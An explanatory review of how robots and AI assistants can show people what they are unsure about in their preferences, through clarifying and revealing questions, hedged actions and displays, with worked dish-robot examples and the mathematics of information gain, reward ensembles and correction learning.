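# How AI systems can show people what they are unsure about in their preferences, and whether it improves correction

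## Uncertainty about preferences, the ways to show it, and how corrections are judged

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system infers what a particular person wants from that person's choices, examples, instructions and complaints. The system may be a robot arm, a car, a home assistant or a chat assistant. It rarely has enough evidence to infer everything, and *preference uncertainty* is what it still does not know about what the person wants.

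If a system hides this uncertainty, the person discovers it when they see something go wrong. A system can also show its uncertainty by asking questions, acting cautiously or displaying its model of the person. Designers who choose to show it hope that people will correct the system where it most needs correcting. A *correction* is any input by which a person changes what the system does or has learned, such as a push on a robot's arm, a request for a change, or a new *demonstration* (the person performing the wanted behaviour as an example).

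### A robot that puts away dishes

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that has learned to stack its owner's dishes but not how high above the table to carry them. For example, the robot might be 95% sure that the owner wants the dishes stacked, but assign 50% probability each to a low and a high carrying height.

Stacking and height are *features*, measurable aspects of behaviour that a person may care about. Let $s$ be 1 if a motion leaves the dishes stacked and 0 if it does not, and let $h$ run from 0 (just above the table) to 1 (as high as the arm goes). A *preference weight* is a number for how much, and in which direction, the person cares about a feature. The *reward function* combines the two into a score for any motion $\xi$:

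$$R(\xi,\theta)=\theta_{\text{stack}}\,s(\xi)+\theta_{\text{height}}\,h(\xi)$$

An owner who wants the plates low has a negative $\theta_{\text{height}}$, so every extra centimetre lowers the score. The robot can measure $s$ and $h$, but it has to infer the weights. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each weight is either +2 or −2. There are then four possible owners, and the robot assigns 47.5% to each of the two who want stacking and 2.5% to each of the two who want the dishes spread out.

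To learn from a choice, the robot needs a model of how people choose. Most of the robotics work uses the *noisily rational* model. If the owner compares motions $A$ and $B$, then

$$P(\text{owner picks }A\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta R(A,\theta)}}{e^{\beta R(A,\theta)}+e^{\beta R(B,\theta)}}$$

People usually pick the option they value more, but they make mistakes more often when the two values are close. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable their choices are, and at $\beta=0$ they choose either option with equal probability.

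Suppose both motions end in a neat stack, but $A$ carries the plates low and $B$ carries them high, and the owner picks $A$. With $\beta=1$, an owner who wants low plates picks $A$ 88% of the time, and an owner who wants high plates picks it 12% of the time. The robot multiplies its probability for each preference by the corresponding percentage, then rescales the results to add up to one. Its belief in "low" rises from 50% to 88%, and a second answer of the same kind raises it to 98%. The 95% on stacking does not change, because both motions stacked the dishes. A demonstration works the same way, except that the robot compares the owner's motion with all the other motions the arm could have made.

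### One push, several messages

A push is harder to interpret than an answer. Suppose the robot is carrying a plate high towards the stack, and the owner shoves the arm down. The shove also knocks the arm sideways, so the plate lands next to the stack. If the robot treats this as a choice of "low and unstacked" over "high and stacked", its belief that the owner prefers "low" correctly rises to 93%. But its belief that the owner wants the plate stacked falls from 95% to 87%, although the shove wasn't meant to express anything about stacking.

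Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *QuickLAP*, study this problem in a semi-autonomous car. The car approaches a construction zone and the driver nudges the wheel. The driver may want to avoid the cones, or to change lanes, or to stay near the puddles, and the same nudge fits all three. Their starting point is a standard model of pushes:

$$P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,\theta)\approx\exp\!\big(\theta^{\top}(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R))-\lambda\lVert\xi_H-\xi_R\rVert^2\big)$$

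Here $\xi_R$ is the motion the car had planned, $\xi_H$ is the motion after the push, and $\Phi$ adds up the features along each. The first term is the reward the driver gains by pushing. The second accounts for effort, since people avoid large pushes. The resulting learning rule shifts every weight in proportion to how much its feature changed, so an accidental change counts as much as an intended one.

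QuickLAP adds speech to pushes. A language model reads an utterance such as "stay away from the cones", identifies the features it concerns, and estimates how far their weights should shift and how specific the words were. The more specific the words, the more the update relies on them rather than on the push. On a simulated two-lane road with a cone and a puddle, pushes alone left an error of 0.59 in the learned weights. Using the words only to select which features a push may change reduced the error to 0.30, and the full method reduced it to 0.08.

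With 15 non-expert drivers at a real steering wheel, the gain was much smaller, from 0.58 to 0.46. Some of their roads were more crowded, and their speech was also less tidy than the simulated speech. People said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

Corrections to a robot arm can be ambiguous in the same way. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In the paper's simulation, a cup stood beside the laptop, and none of the learners that received only arm movements identified the laptop as the thing to avoid. One of them did when the correction moved the laptop and left the arm's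 path unchanged.

This is one reason showing uncertainty could help. An owner who knows that only the height is uncertain can take care to change only the height.

### Facts, indifference and missing evidence

The dish robot may also be unsure whether the shelf is full, because its camera has a poor view. This is uncertainty about the world, not about the owner's preferences. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a home assistant with an unreliable sensor may do better to wait for another reading than to interrupt anyone.

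Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tested how much clarifying an ambiguous question helps language models answer it. Their questions included who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" was, which has one answer for the recording and another for the tour. Specifying the intended meaning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59% to 69%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%, because it mostly lacked the facts. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification lowered the uncertainty of two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, most on ambiguous questions and least where they lacked knowledge. A single figure such as "72% confident" is therefore of limited use, because the reader cannot tell from it whether clarifying the question would help.

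Within preferences there is a second distinction, and it is easier to miss. Suppose the owner demonstrates the task ten times and the carrying height wanders. Perhaps the owner is indifferent to height. Or perhaps the owner cares, but was concentrating on the stack. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why more demonstrations of the same kind cannot settle this. They give each feature $\phi_i$ its own attention level $\beta_i$:

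$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the data. If it is near zero, either the person does not care about height ($\theta_i\approx0$) or was not attending to it ($\beta_i\approx0$), and both explanations predict the same ten demonstrations. Height is then an *underspecified feature*, meaning that the input so far is not enough to fix its weight. Settling the question requires asking the person, which the coffee-carrying robot does by naming the feature it is unsure about.

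A robot's belief about a feature's weight can distinguish a person's indifference from the robot's own uncertainty, even when the best guess is the same. The follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), gives an irrelevant feature a narrow peak at a weight of zero and an underspecified feature a flat distribution centred on zero. The best guess is zero in both cases, so showing only best guesses would make indifference and uncertainty look identical. The robot identifies irrelevant features by querying a language model about the task, which probably works for owners with typical preferences and less well for those with unusual ones.

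Some people have no stable preference to find. An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should notice when ambiguity persists despite plenty of observation, then stop asking and pick something reversible. Some tests of chat assistants avoid this problem by defining in advance what the user cares about. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the simulated user has a list of the specifications that matter, and any reasonable assumption is acceptable for everything else. Real users may still care about details they haven't mentioned.

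### Three ways to show what is open

A *clarifying question* is a question the system asks to settle a preference before or while it acts. Designers often choose the question with the highest information gain, the expected fall in the system's uncertainty from hearing the answer. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey noticed that such questions can mislead people about what the system has learned. The dish robot might offer one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes and another that stays high and leaves them scattered. The robot learns about height from the owner's answer, but the owner reasonably concludes that it has not understood stacking either. Habibian and colleagues therefore propose *revealing questions*, chosen so that the person can infer from them what the system has and has not learned. In this example, both motions would stack the dishes and differ only in height.

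A *hedged action* is acceptable under several possible preferences, can be undone, or leaves the choice to the person. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the first kind precisely. The system lists the actions the person would accept under each preference they might have. If an action is on every list, the system should take it without asking. For example, if both kinds of owner would accept a middle height, the dish robot can use that height without asking. This is surprisingly hard for language models. GPT-6-Astra made 321 wrong decisions in 4,320 tasks, and 303 of them were on tasks where it could have acted straight away.

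A display shows the system's model of the person directly, as text, numbers, an image, a light or a vibration. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) calls such signals explicit, and calls signals implicit if people have to infer them from what the robot does. Most questions and hedged actions are implicit.

| Way of showing | What the person can learn from it | What it costs them | How they can misread it |
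|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question ("carried like this, or like this?") | Which preference is open at the moment | An interruption and a decision each time | As doubt about everything that differs between the options, stacking included |
| Hedged action (carrying at middle height, pausing within reach) | That something is open, if they are watching closely | Slower or second-best work | As a firm preference for the middle, or as clumsiness |
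| Display ("stacking 95%, height undecided") | Settled and open preferences side by side | Time to read it and to keep checking it | As proof that everything marked "settled" is right |

The misreading in the last row matters most for correction. An and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, warn that uncertainty displays and explanations sometimes increase *over-reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

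### How studies score the corrections

*Targeting* is the extent to which a person's corrections address the points where the system is unsure or wrong. The simplest measure is the share of corrections that do so. If the owner makes ten corrections and eight concern height, targeting is 80%, whereas corrections spread at random over two features would average 50%. But a system can be wrong about something it is sure of. If this owner is one of the few who want the dishes spread out, the robot is confident but mistaken about stacking. A display that draws all ten corrections to height would then score 100% on uncertain points and leave that mistake uncorrected. Laboratory studies can check for this because the experimenter usually tells participants what to want, but in everyday use the true preference is unknown. Some studies rely on self-report, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* does by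 asking participants which features they had emphasised.

*Mental-model discrepancy* is the gap between what a person thinks the system has learned and what it has actually learned. Researchers can't observe this gap directly in people, so most studies use questionnaires, for example a five-point rating of how well the robot understands each preference. In simulations, they can calculate it exactly. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures it in bits, where one bit means that the teacher thinks twice as many possibilities remain open as actually do. If the owner's partner settled the height question yesterday and the owner hasn't heard, the discrepancy is one bit, and the owner will probably waste a correction on that question.

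For the quality of the learned reward there are two common scores. Weight error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, $\lVert\theta^*-\theta\rVert^2$. *Regret* is the reward the person loses because the robot acts on what it learned:

$$\text{Regret}=R(\xi_{\theta^*},\theta^*)-R(\xi_{\theta},\theta^*)$$

where $\xi_\theta$ is the best motion under weights $\theta$. These two can disagree. If the true height weight is −2 and the robot has learned −0.5, the weight error is large and the regret is zero, because both weights put the plates as low as they can go. If the truth is −0.1 and the robot has learned +0.1, the weights nearly match, yet the arm carries the plates at full height.

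Other studies, mostly of assistants whose output a person reviews, measure errors caught, which is the share of the system's mistakes that the person notices and changes. A fair count also includes the correct outputs that people changed, because someone who distrusts every output would catch all the errors. The measures of time and effort are minutes spent, number of inputs, and workload, which is usually scored with a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

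A good score on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others. Perfect targeting can make the learned reward worse. In simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot told people to attend only to the feature it was unsure about. When a single feature was underspecified, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then declined, because the answers gave a lot of information about that feature but none about how to weigh it against the rest. For example, an owner who thinks only about height won't reveal how much height they would give up for a good stack.

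Feedback that improves people's understanding can also demand more effort from them. In a 2017 experiment by Dini and colleagues, cited in the review by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, denser feedback made people more aware of what the robot was doing but raised their mental workload. People also don't necessarily prefer the method that works better. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the 12 participants taught the robot better and reported less workload when it explained what it was unsure about, but their rankings of the methods showed no significant preference for the explanations.

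Two measures of learning can lead to different conclusions even about the same people. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 participants take turns teaching a robot with a hidden, simulated co-teacher. In one condition, the robot summarised its own belief. In another, it chose the statement that would best correct the participant's outdated understanding of it. The corrective statements left the robot's final belief closer to the true preferences by a small margin (0.24 standard deviations). The difference in how much regret participants removed in their own turns was 0.07 and not significant. The final belief also reflects everything the co-teacher taught, so the regret measure is the one that isolates what people did with the information.

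## Mathematical models of choosing questions and informing the teacher

The dish robot can ask its owner about stacking or about height. To choose between them it needs a number for what each answer would be worth, and most models use information gain. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the robot is:

$$H(\theta)=-\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\log_2P(\theta)$$

Entropy is zero bits if the robot is certain and one bit if it is split evenly between two possibilities. The dish robot, 95% sure about stacking and evenly split on height, has an entropy of 1.29 bits. The information gain of a question $Q$ is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer $q$:

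$$I(\theta;q\mid Q)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(\theta\mid q,Q)\big]$$

### What a question is worth

Assume first that answers are noiseless, meaning that the owner always picks the motion they value more. If both motions stack the dishes and only the height differs, the two answers are equally likely and either one settles the height. The entropy falls from 1.29 to 0.29 bits, a gain of 1 bit. If the motions differ only in stacking, the gain is

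$$-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.07+0.22=0.29\text{ bits}$$

So the robot should ask about height.

The 0.29 bits is an average over two possible answers. An answer to which the robot gave probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. With probability 0.95 the owner confirms stacking, which carries 0.07 bits, and with probability 0.05 the owner says the opposite, which carries 4.3 bits. An owner who wants the dishes spread out can therefore give the robot more information by saying so than by answering any question about height, but a robot that ranks its questions by expected information gain will not ask about stacking first.

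According to Mirenzi and Admoni, a learner gains at most one bit on average from any question with two options, because it does not know the answer in advance. A person who knows the target can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters or more of the remaining possibilities, which gives at least two bits.

A robot that has learned from poor demonstrations can be confidently wrong, and it then spends its early questions undoing its own errors. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues address this by flattening the robot's belief about underspecified features before it chooses its first question. In simulations with an arm carrying a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, this beat the standard method by 13.0% in learned reward after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions, when two features were underspecified.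 However, when the robot wrongly flattened its belief about a feature that the demonstrations had conveyed well, it lost useful information and had to ask for it again.

Real owners are only noisily rational. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rearranged the formula to show how information gain allows for this:

$$I(\theta;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(q\mid\theta,Q)\big]$$

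The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the owner will answer. The second is how unsure the owner would be while answering. The best question is easy for the owner to answer, but the robot can't predict the answer. With the noisily rational model and $\beta=1$, asking the owner to compare the lowest carrying height with the highest gives the robot 0.47 bits of information. Asking about two heights a tenth of the range apart gives 0.007 bits, although the robot is equally unsure of the answer.

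An older criterion, volume removal, did not account for how hard a question is for the owner to answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are identical. In practice the search usually stopped at a better question, but it could still select one such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable, so robots choose one question at a time. If the robot picks from a finite set of questions, asking about three times as many as the best series contains guarantees at least 95% of that series' information. Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule, in which the robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. If the designer sets the penalty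 for interrupting the owner at 0.4 bits and answers are noiseless, the dish robot asks about height and then stops, leaving a 5% chance that it is wrong about stacking. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on the penalty, which someone has to choose because the mathematics does not determine it.

Information gain can also help a robot choose what kind of input to request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that must learn which side effects a person minds, such as broken vases. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often in the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It then chooses whether to ask for approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration, based partly on how much effort each one takes and how likely the person is to provide it. The method used feedback efficiently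 in four simulated settings, but the simulated person's feedback was always immediate and accurate.

### Disagreement among reward models

These models all require a belief that the robot can write down. The dish robot can list its four possible owners. Many systems instead use a neural network as the reward function. Such a network has thousands of parameters with no individual meaning, and nobody can list all the possible networks.

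Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, get round this by training three networks separately on the same human input. Each network starts from different random values. Where the input settles which of two motions is better, the networks should agree. Where it doesn't, they may disagree, and the robot treats their disagreement as its uncertainty. For $m$ networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ and a question with two motions, the information gain is approximately

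$$I\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(\xi_i\mid\theta_j)\,\log_2\frac{m\,P(\xi_i\mid\theta_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}P(\xi_i\mid\theta_l)}$$

where $P(\xi_i\mid\theta_j)$ is the probability that a person with reward function $\theta_j$ picks motion $\xi_i$. Bıyık and colleagues use the same formula with weights drawn at random from the belief. Mehta and Losey put the trained networks in their place.

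Suppose two networks strongly favour low plates and the third strongly favours high ones. Asking about height would then yield 0.92 bits of information. If all three networks rate the motions as equal, the question yields nothing, because both answers are equally likely whichever network is right. It also yields nothing if all three strongly favour low plates, but in that case they may share an error that the robot cannot detect.

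Early evidence from language models suggested that shared blind spots were a serious problem. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained sets of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Selecting 4,096 comparisons for labelling by how much the models disagreed worked no better than selecting them at random. Disagreement was only weakly correlated with error, at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike, since all started from the same pretrained language model.

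*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they still scored the same responses differently. This shows that reward models disagree, but not that their disagreement identifies their errors. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, two of them based on training several models or parts of models. No method was consistently best. The size and starting point of the underlying language model mattered more than the method, and methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when it had already learned to score responses. *RewardUQ* did not test whether the uncertainty estimates lead to better questions.

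These language reward models also learn from comparisons pooled across raters, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about what raters in general prefer. Low disagreement is weak evidence that the models predict an unusual user's preferences correctly.

### Why the most informative question can mislead

Maximising information gain can produce the misleading questions that Habibian and colleagues warn about. This happens in the dish robot example once the robot's arm has realistic limits.

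A robot arm has to come down to stack plates, so suppose a motion that stacks them can average at most half the full height, while one that scatters them can stay at the top throughout. Comparing two stacking motions, at heights 0 and 0.5, gives 0.16 bits of information, because the heights are too close for a reliable answer. Comparing a low motion that stacks with a high one that scatters gives 0.29 bits, and comparing a low and a high motion that both scatter gives 0.47 bits. A robot that chooses questions only by how much information they give will ask the last one. Its owner will see two motions that leave plates all over the table and will reasonably conclude that the robot has learned nothing about stacking.

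To prevent this, the robot needs a model of what the owner concludes. Habibian and colleagues begin by reducing the robot's belief to something a person could grasp. For every set of weights $\theta$ that the robot considers possible, it works out the best motion $\xi_\theta$ and measures that motion's features $f$. The summary is the mean and spread of those features:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[f(\xi_\theta)\big],\qquad \sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[f(\xi_\theta)\big],\qquad z^*=(\mu,\sigma)$$

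The mean describes what the robot would do if it started work now, and the spread describes where it might do something else. For the dish robot, stacking has a mean of 0.95 and a spread of 0.22, and height has a mean of 0.26 and a spread of 0.27.

The owner can't see $z^*$, but can watch the questions. The model assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. If $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and spread of the features across the motions in a question, then

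$$P(Q\mid z)\propto\exp\big(-\lVert(\mu_Q,\sigma_Q)-z\rVert^2\big)$$

A feature that stays the same in every option looks settled, and a feature that varies looks open. The owner remembers the last $k$ questions and combines them into a belief about the robot's knowledge:

$$b_H(z)\propto P(z)\prod_{\text{last }k}P(Q\mid z)$$

The robot then picks the question that maximises

$$I(\theta;q\mid Q)+\lambda\,b_H(z^*)$$

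The second term is the probability the owner would assign to the truth about the robot. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight this term gets relative to learning quickly. At $\lambda=0$ the robot asks the most informative question, and at very large $\lambda$ it asks the one that reveals the most about itself to the owner.

The table applies this to the three questions above, for an owner who remembers only the current question and had no earlier opinion. "Match" is the exponential in the formula for $P(Q\mid z)$, evaluated at the robot's true summary. It is used in place of $b_H(z^*)$.

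| Motions the owner compares | Information gain (bits) | Match with what the robot knows | Total at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stack, one low and one at half height | 0.16 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| One stacks and stays low, the other scatters and stays high | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Both scatter, one low and one high | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

More informative questions give the owner a less accurate picture of what the robot is unsure about. In this example, the robot switches from the third question to the first when $\lambda$ rises above about 0.52. It then learns about a third as much from the answer, but the owner correctly sees that the robot is unsure only about the height.

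### Why questions become revealing over time

Habibian and colleagues prove that, for any positive $\lambda$, a robot using the combined objective eventually asks purely revealing questions. Each answer leaves less to learn, so the information gain of further questions shrinks towards zero. The dish robot, for example, starts with 1.29 bits of uncertainty, and no series of answers can give it more information than that on average. The value of informing the owner does not shrink this way, so eventually the choice of question depends only on that value.

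The proof assumes that the owner's preferences stay fixed and that every answer is consistent with them. Suppose the owner twice compares the lowest and highest carrying heights for plates and chooses the lowest both times. The robot is then 98% sure that the owner prefers plates carried low. If the owner buys a cat that sits on the table, and the preference reverses, the robot still calculates that another question about height would provide at most 0.13 bits of information.

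A revealing question can be useful even then. Both of its motions will keep the plates low, so the owner can see that the robot is sure about the height and wrong. The same goes for an owner who never wanted the dishes stacked. But the owner cannot ask for a higher motion by choosing between two low ones. To make the correction, the owner has to be able to push the arm, give a new demonstration or reject both options. The model covers what the owner learns about the robot, but not how the owner then corrects it.

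### Simulated people who watch the questions

Habibian and colleagues compared informative, revealing, combined and random questions by simulating 100 users with random preferences in two settings. In one, a robot arm had to learn the user's preferences for its height, its distance from a ball and whether it finished above a bowl. In the other, a car had to learn the user's preferences for its speed and its distances from obstacles and the centre of the lane. Each user answered 20 questions and could answer "I don't know".

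Simulated users learned no more about the robot from informative questions than from random ones. Revealing questions kept the users well informed, but the robot learned their preferences about as slowly as it did from random questions. With the combined objective ($\lambda=1$), the robot learned about as fast as it did from informative questions, and the users were about as well informed as they were with revealing questions. The users answered "I don't know" slightly less often than with purely informative questions.

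The value of $\lambda$ did not need to be chosen precisely. It ranged from 0.5 to 1,000 in the simulations. Higher values favoured the user's understanding over the robot's learning, but even at 0.5 the questions revealed more than purely informative ones.

The number of questions users remembered mattered more. Users who remembered only the latest question never improved their understanding of the robot, however many questions they saw. Remembering the last three was enough to bring users as close to the truth as the method allowed, so they didn't need to remember all 20. Three questions are easy to remember if they come within a few minutes, but if a home robot asks one a week, its owner would have to remember a question from two weeks ago to get the same result.

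These results are somewhat circular. The simulated users interpreted the questions with the same model that the robot used to choose them, so they were bound to understand a robot that optimised for that model. The simulations do show that one question can serve both purposes without much loss to either, but not that people interpret questions this way, which Habibian and colleagues tested separately with human participants. The model also assumes that the robot's knowledge is constant over the last $k$ questions, which is least accurate at the beginning, when the robot learns fastest.

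### A teacher who tracks the learner

With questions, the robot decides what the person teaches next. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, leave that decision to the person and have the robot show what it currently expects. Their task is tidying. Each time the person picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin where it thinks the object belongs, and moves faster the surer it is:

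$$v=v_{\max}\,P(\hat a),\qquad P(\hat a)=\sum_{\theta}P(\hat a\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the placement the robot predicts and $b$ is its belief. The person then puts the object where it belongs, and the robot learns from that placement.

To work out whether this should help, Huang and colleagues model an ideal teacher. This teacher knows the right way to sort the objects and knows exactly how the robot learns from an example, but does not know what the robot believed at the start. The teacher keeps a list of possible robot beliefs, and after each guess raises the probability of those that predicted both the guess and its speed:

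$$P(b\mid\hat a,v)\propto P(b)\,P(\hat a\mid b)\,\mathcal{N}\big(v;\;v_{\max}P(\hat a\mid b),\;s^2\big)$$

The last factor is a bell curve with variance $s^2$, which allows for imprecise speeds. The teacher then updates every belief on the list as the robot would after seeing the example. To choose the next object, the teacher calculates how well the robot would sort after each possible example, averages over the list, and picks the example with the best average.

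Suppose the dish robot arrives from the factory 95% sure that people want their plates spread out, and the owner shows it one stack. Under the same choice model as before, an owner who assumes the robot started at 50% will calculate that it is now 88% sure that people want stacks. It is actually 28% sure, and would still spread the plates out. If the robot had indicated its guess first, it would have turned towards an empty part of the table at 84% of full speed, and the owner would have known at once that something was wrong. The owner would have to show it three stacks to make it more than 95% sure that people want stacks.

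Huang and colleagues simulated teachers with 50 objects and three bins. When the robot started with a wrong prior belief, as in this example, teachers who saw its guesses chose better examples, and the robot sorted better. They also simulated a robot that lacked one of the features it needed. A robot that cannot represent shape, for instance, cannot learn to match objects to bins by shape, whatever examples it is given. Showing its guesses did not improve this robot's sorting, but it gave teachers an accurate estimate of how well the robot could sort, which they substantially overestimated without the guesses. From an accurate estimate, a teacher can tell when to stop, and sometimes which feature is missing. Their experiments with people had broadly similar results.

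The model therefore predicts that feedback will improve corrections only where corrections can work. Elsewhere, feedback can at most save the teacher's time and discourage misplaced trust.

The ideal teacher knows how the robot updates its belief, whereas a real owner may think that one clear example is enough, or that the robot copies motions without generalising from them. The ideal teacher's list of possibilities also always includes the robot's true condition. In the missing-feature simulations, the teacher considered one robot with all the features and one for each feature that might be absent. A real owner who has never thought that a robot might be unable to perceive shape can't arrive at that explanation by watching it guess. Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler teacher, who tracks a single estimate and revises it only when the robot's guess contradicts it. This teacher still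 followed the robot's progress accurately in most conditions.

Speed is also an ambiguous signal. $P(\hat a)$ is low when the robot hasn't learned what the owner wants, but also when it has learned that the owner is indifferent, because an indifferent owner's next placement is unpredictable. A teacher who sees the robot slow down may then keep giving examples of placements where the owner doesn't care.

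### Teachers who fall out of date

Both models use what the robot shows to correct the person's picture of it. A robot can go further by estimating what the person currently thinks and correcting that. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) describes a robot that learns a rule for sorting cards while estimating what its teacher believes about it, including whether the teacher considers it a rational learner. The robot adds an expression of confidence to its statements. Without one, the teacher can mistake a tentative "I think it's by colour" for a settled conclusion and move on too early.

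Mirenzi and Admoni apply the same idea to households where several people teach one robot. In their simulations, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the robot needed about half as many rounds as a robot choosing its own questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, they lost part of that advantage because each repeated things the robot had already learned.

The robot can correct a teacher's outdated picture of its belief by showing the teacher two motions and indicating which it now rates as better. The pair can either summarise the robot's average belief or target what the teacher has wrong. For a targeted pair, the robot picks, from the pairs consistent with its belief, the one that rules out the most of what the teacher wrongly considers possible. In a worked example with two features, a teacher had missed a lesson worth two bits. The targeted pair brought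 the teacher fully up to date, while the summary recovered only 0.68 bits. Targeted pairs also recovered more of the lost advantage than summaries did in the simulations with four teachers.

To choose a targeted pair, the robot has to know what the teacher believes. In the simulations, its model of the teacher was correct by construction. With a real teacher, the robot has to assume that the person has absorbed everything it has shown them and updates their picture of the robot exactly as the robot updates its own belief.

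## Mathematical models of cautious action and deferring to a person

Information gain measures how much the dish robot would learn from an answer, but not whether the answer is worth interrupting the person for. That depends on what the robot could do without asking and on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose a load carried at the height the owner wants is worth 10 to the owner, and one carried at the wrong height is worth −10. A middle height is worth 4 to either kind of owner, and asking costs 1. Let $p$ be the robot's probability for whichever height it considers likelier. If the owner answers without error, the robot's options are worth

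$$\text{act}=10p-10(1-p)=20p-10,\qquad \text{middle}=4,\qquad \text{ask}=10-1=9$$

When the robot is 50% sure, acting is worth 0, choosing the middle height is worth 4 and asking is worth 9, so the robot should ask. Acting becomes as good as asking only when the robot is 95% sure.

### When asking becomes dearer

If asking reduces the payoff by $c$, it is worth $10-c$. Asking is then better than choosing the middle height when $c < 6$, and better than acting when $p < 1-c/20$.

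| Cost of asking | Ask if belief is | Use the middle height if belief is | Act on the best guess if belief is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 95% | (never) | above 95% |
| 3 | below 85% | (never) | above 85% |
| 5 | below 75% | (never) | above 75% |
| 8 | (never) | below 70% | above 70% |

As the penalty for asking a question rises from 1 to 5, the robot therefore asks less and guesses more. The cautious choice, the middle height, becomes the best one only once the penalty passes 6.

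These figures treat each load of dishes separately. If one answer settles the height for the next ten loads, asking is worth $100-c$ and the middle height is worth 40, so the robot should ask as long as the cost is below 60. Unreliable answers make asking less valuable. If the owner gives the wrong answer 12% of the time and the robot may ask only once, asking at 50% belief is worth 6.6 instead of 9, and the middle height is better once the cost exceeds 3.6.

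### Compromises and reversible steps

The middle height is a compromise, the simplest kind of hedged action. Its value depends on how well it satisfies each preference the owner might have. If a lamp hangs over the table and the owner wants the plates to pass either well below or well above it, the middle height is the worst choice.

A reversible step doesn't need a tolerable middle. The robot could start low and let the owner object. Suppose that changing height halfway costs 2, and that an owner who wants the plates high objects in time with probability $w$. At 50% belief, starting low is worth

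$$0.5\times10+0.5\times\big[8w-10(1-w)\big]=9w$$

This is as good as asking if the owner always objects in time. It beats the middle height only if the owner objects more than 44% of the time, so it is a poor choice for a robot that works while its owner is in another room.

A robot can also avoid whatever it is unsure about or wait for approval before it acts, but both approaches need a little more mathematics.

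### Avoiding what the corrections left open

Suppose the owner pushes a robot's arm, which is carrying coffee, away from a laptop, and this also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot that keeps only its best estimate of the weights will avoid both from then on, even if the owner would have liked the cup to pass over the table.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, add a record of how unsure the robot is about each weight. They use a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the set of preference weights $\theta$, and every correction is a measurement of it:

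$$\hat\theta\leftarrow\hat\theta+K\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

$$K=(\Sigma+M)H^{\top}\big[H(\Sigma+M)H^{\top}+N\big]^{-1},\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow(I-KH)(\Sigma+M)$$

As before, $\Phi(\xi_R)$ and $\Phi(\xi_H)$ are the features of the planned and corrected motions. Older methods multiplied the difference between them by a fixed learning rate. Here the multiplier $K$ depends on $\Sigma$, the robot's uncertainty about the weights. $N$ is the imprecision of the corrections, $M$ is how far the preferences may drift between corrections, and $H$ is how much the person's intended features would change if the weights changed.

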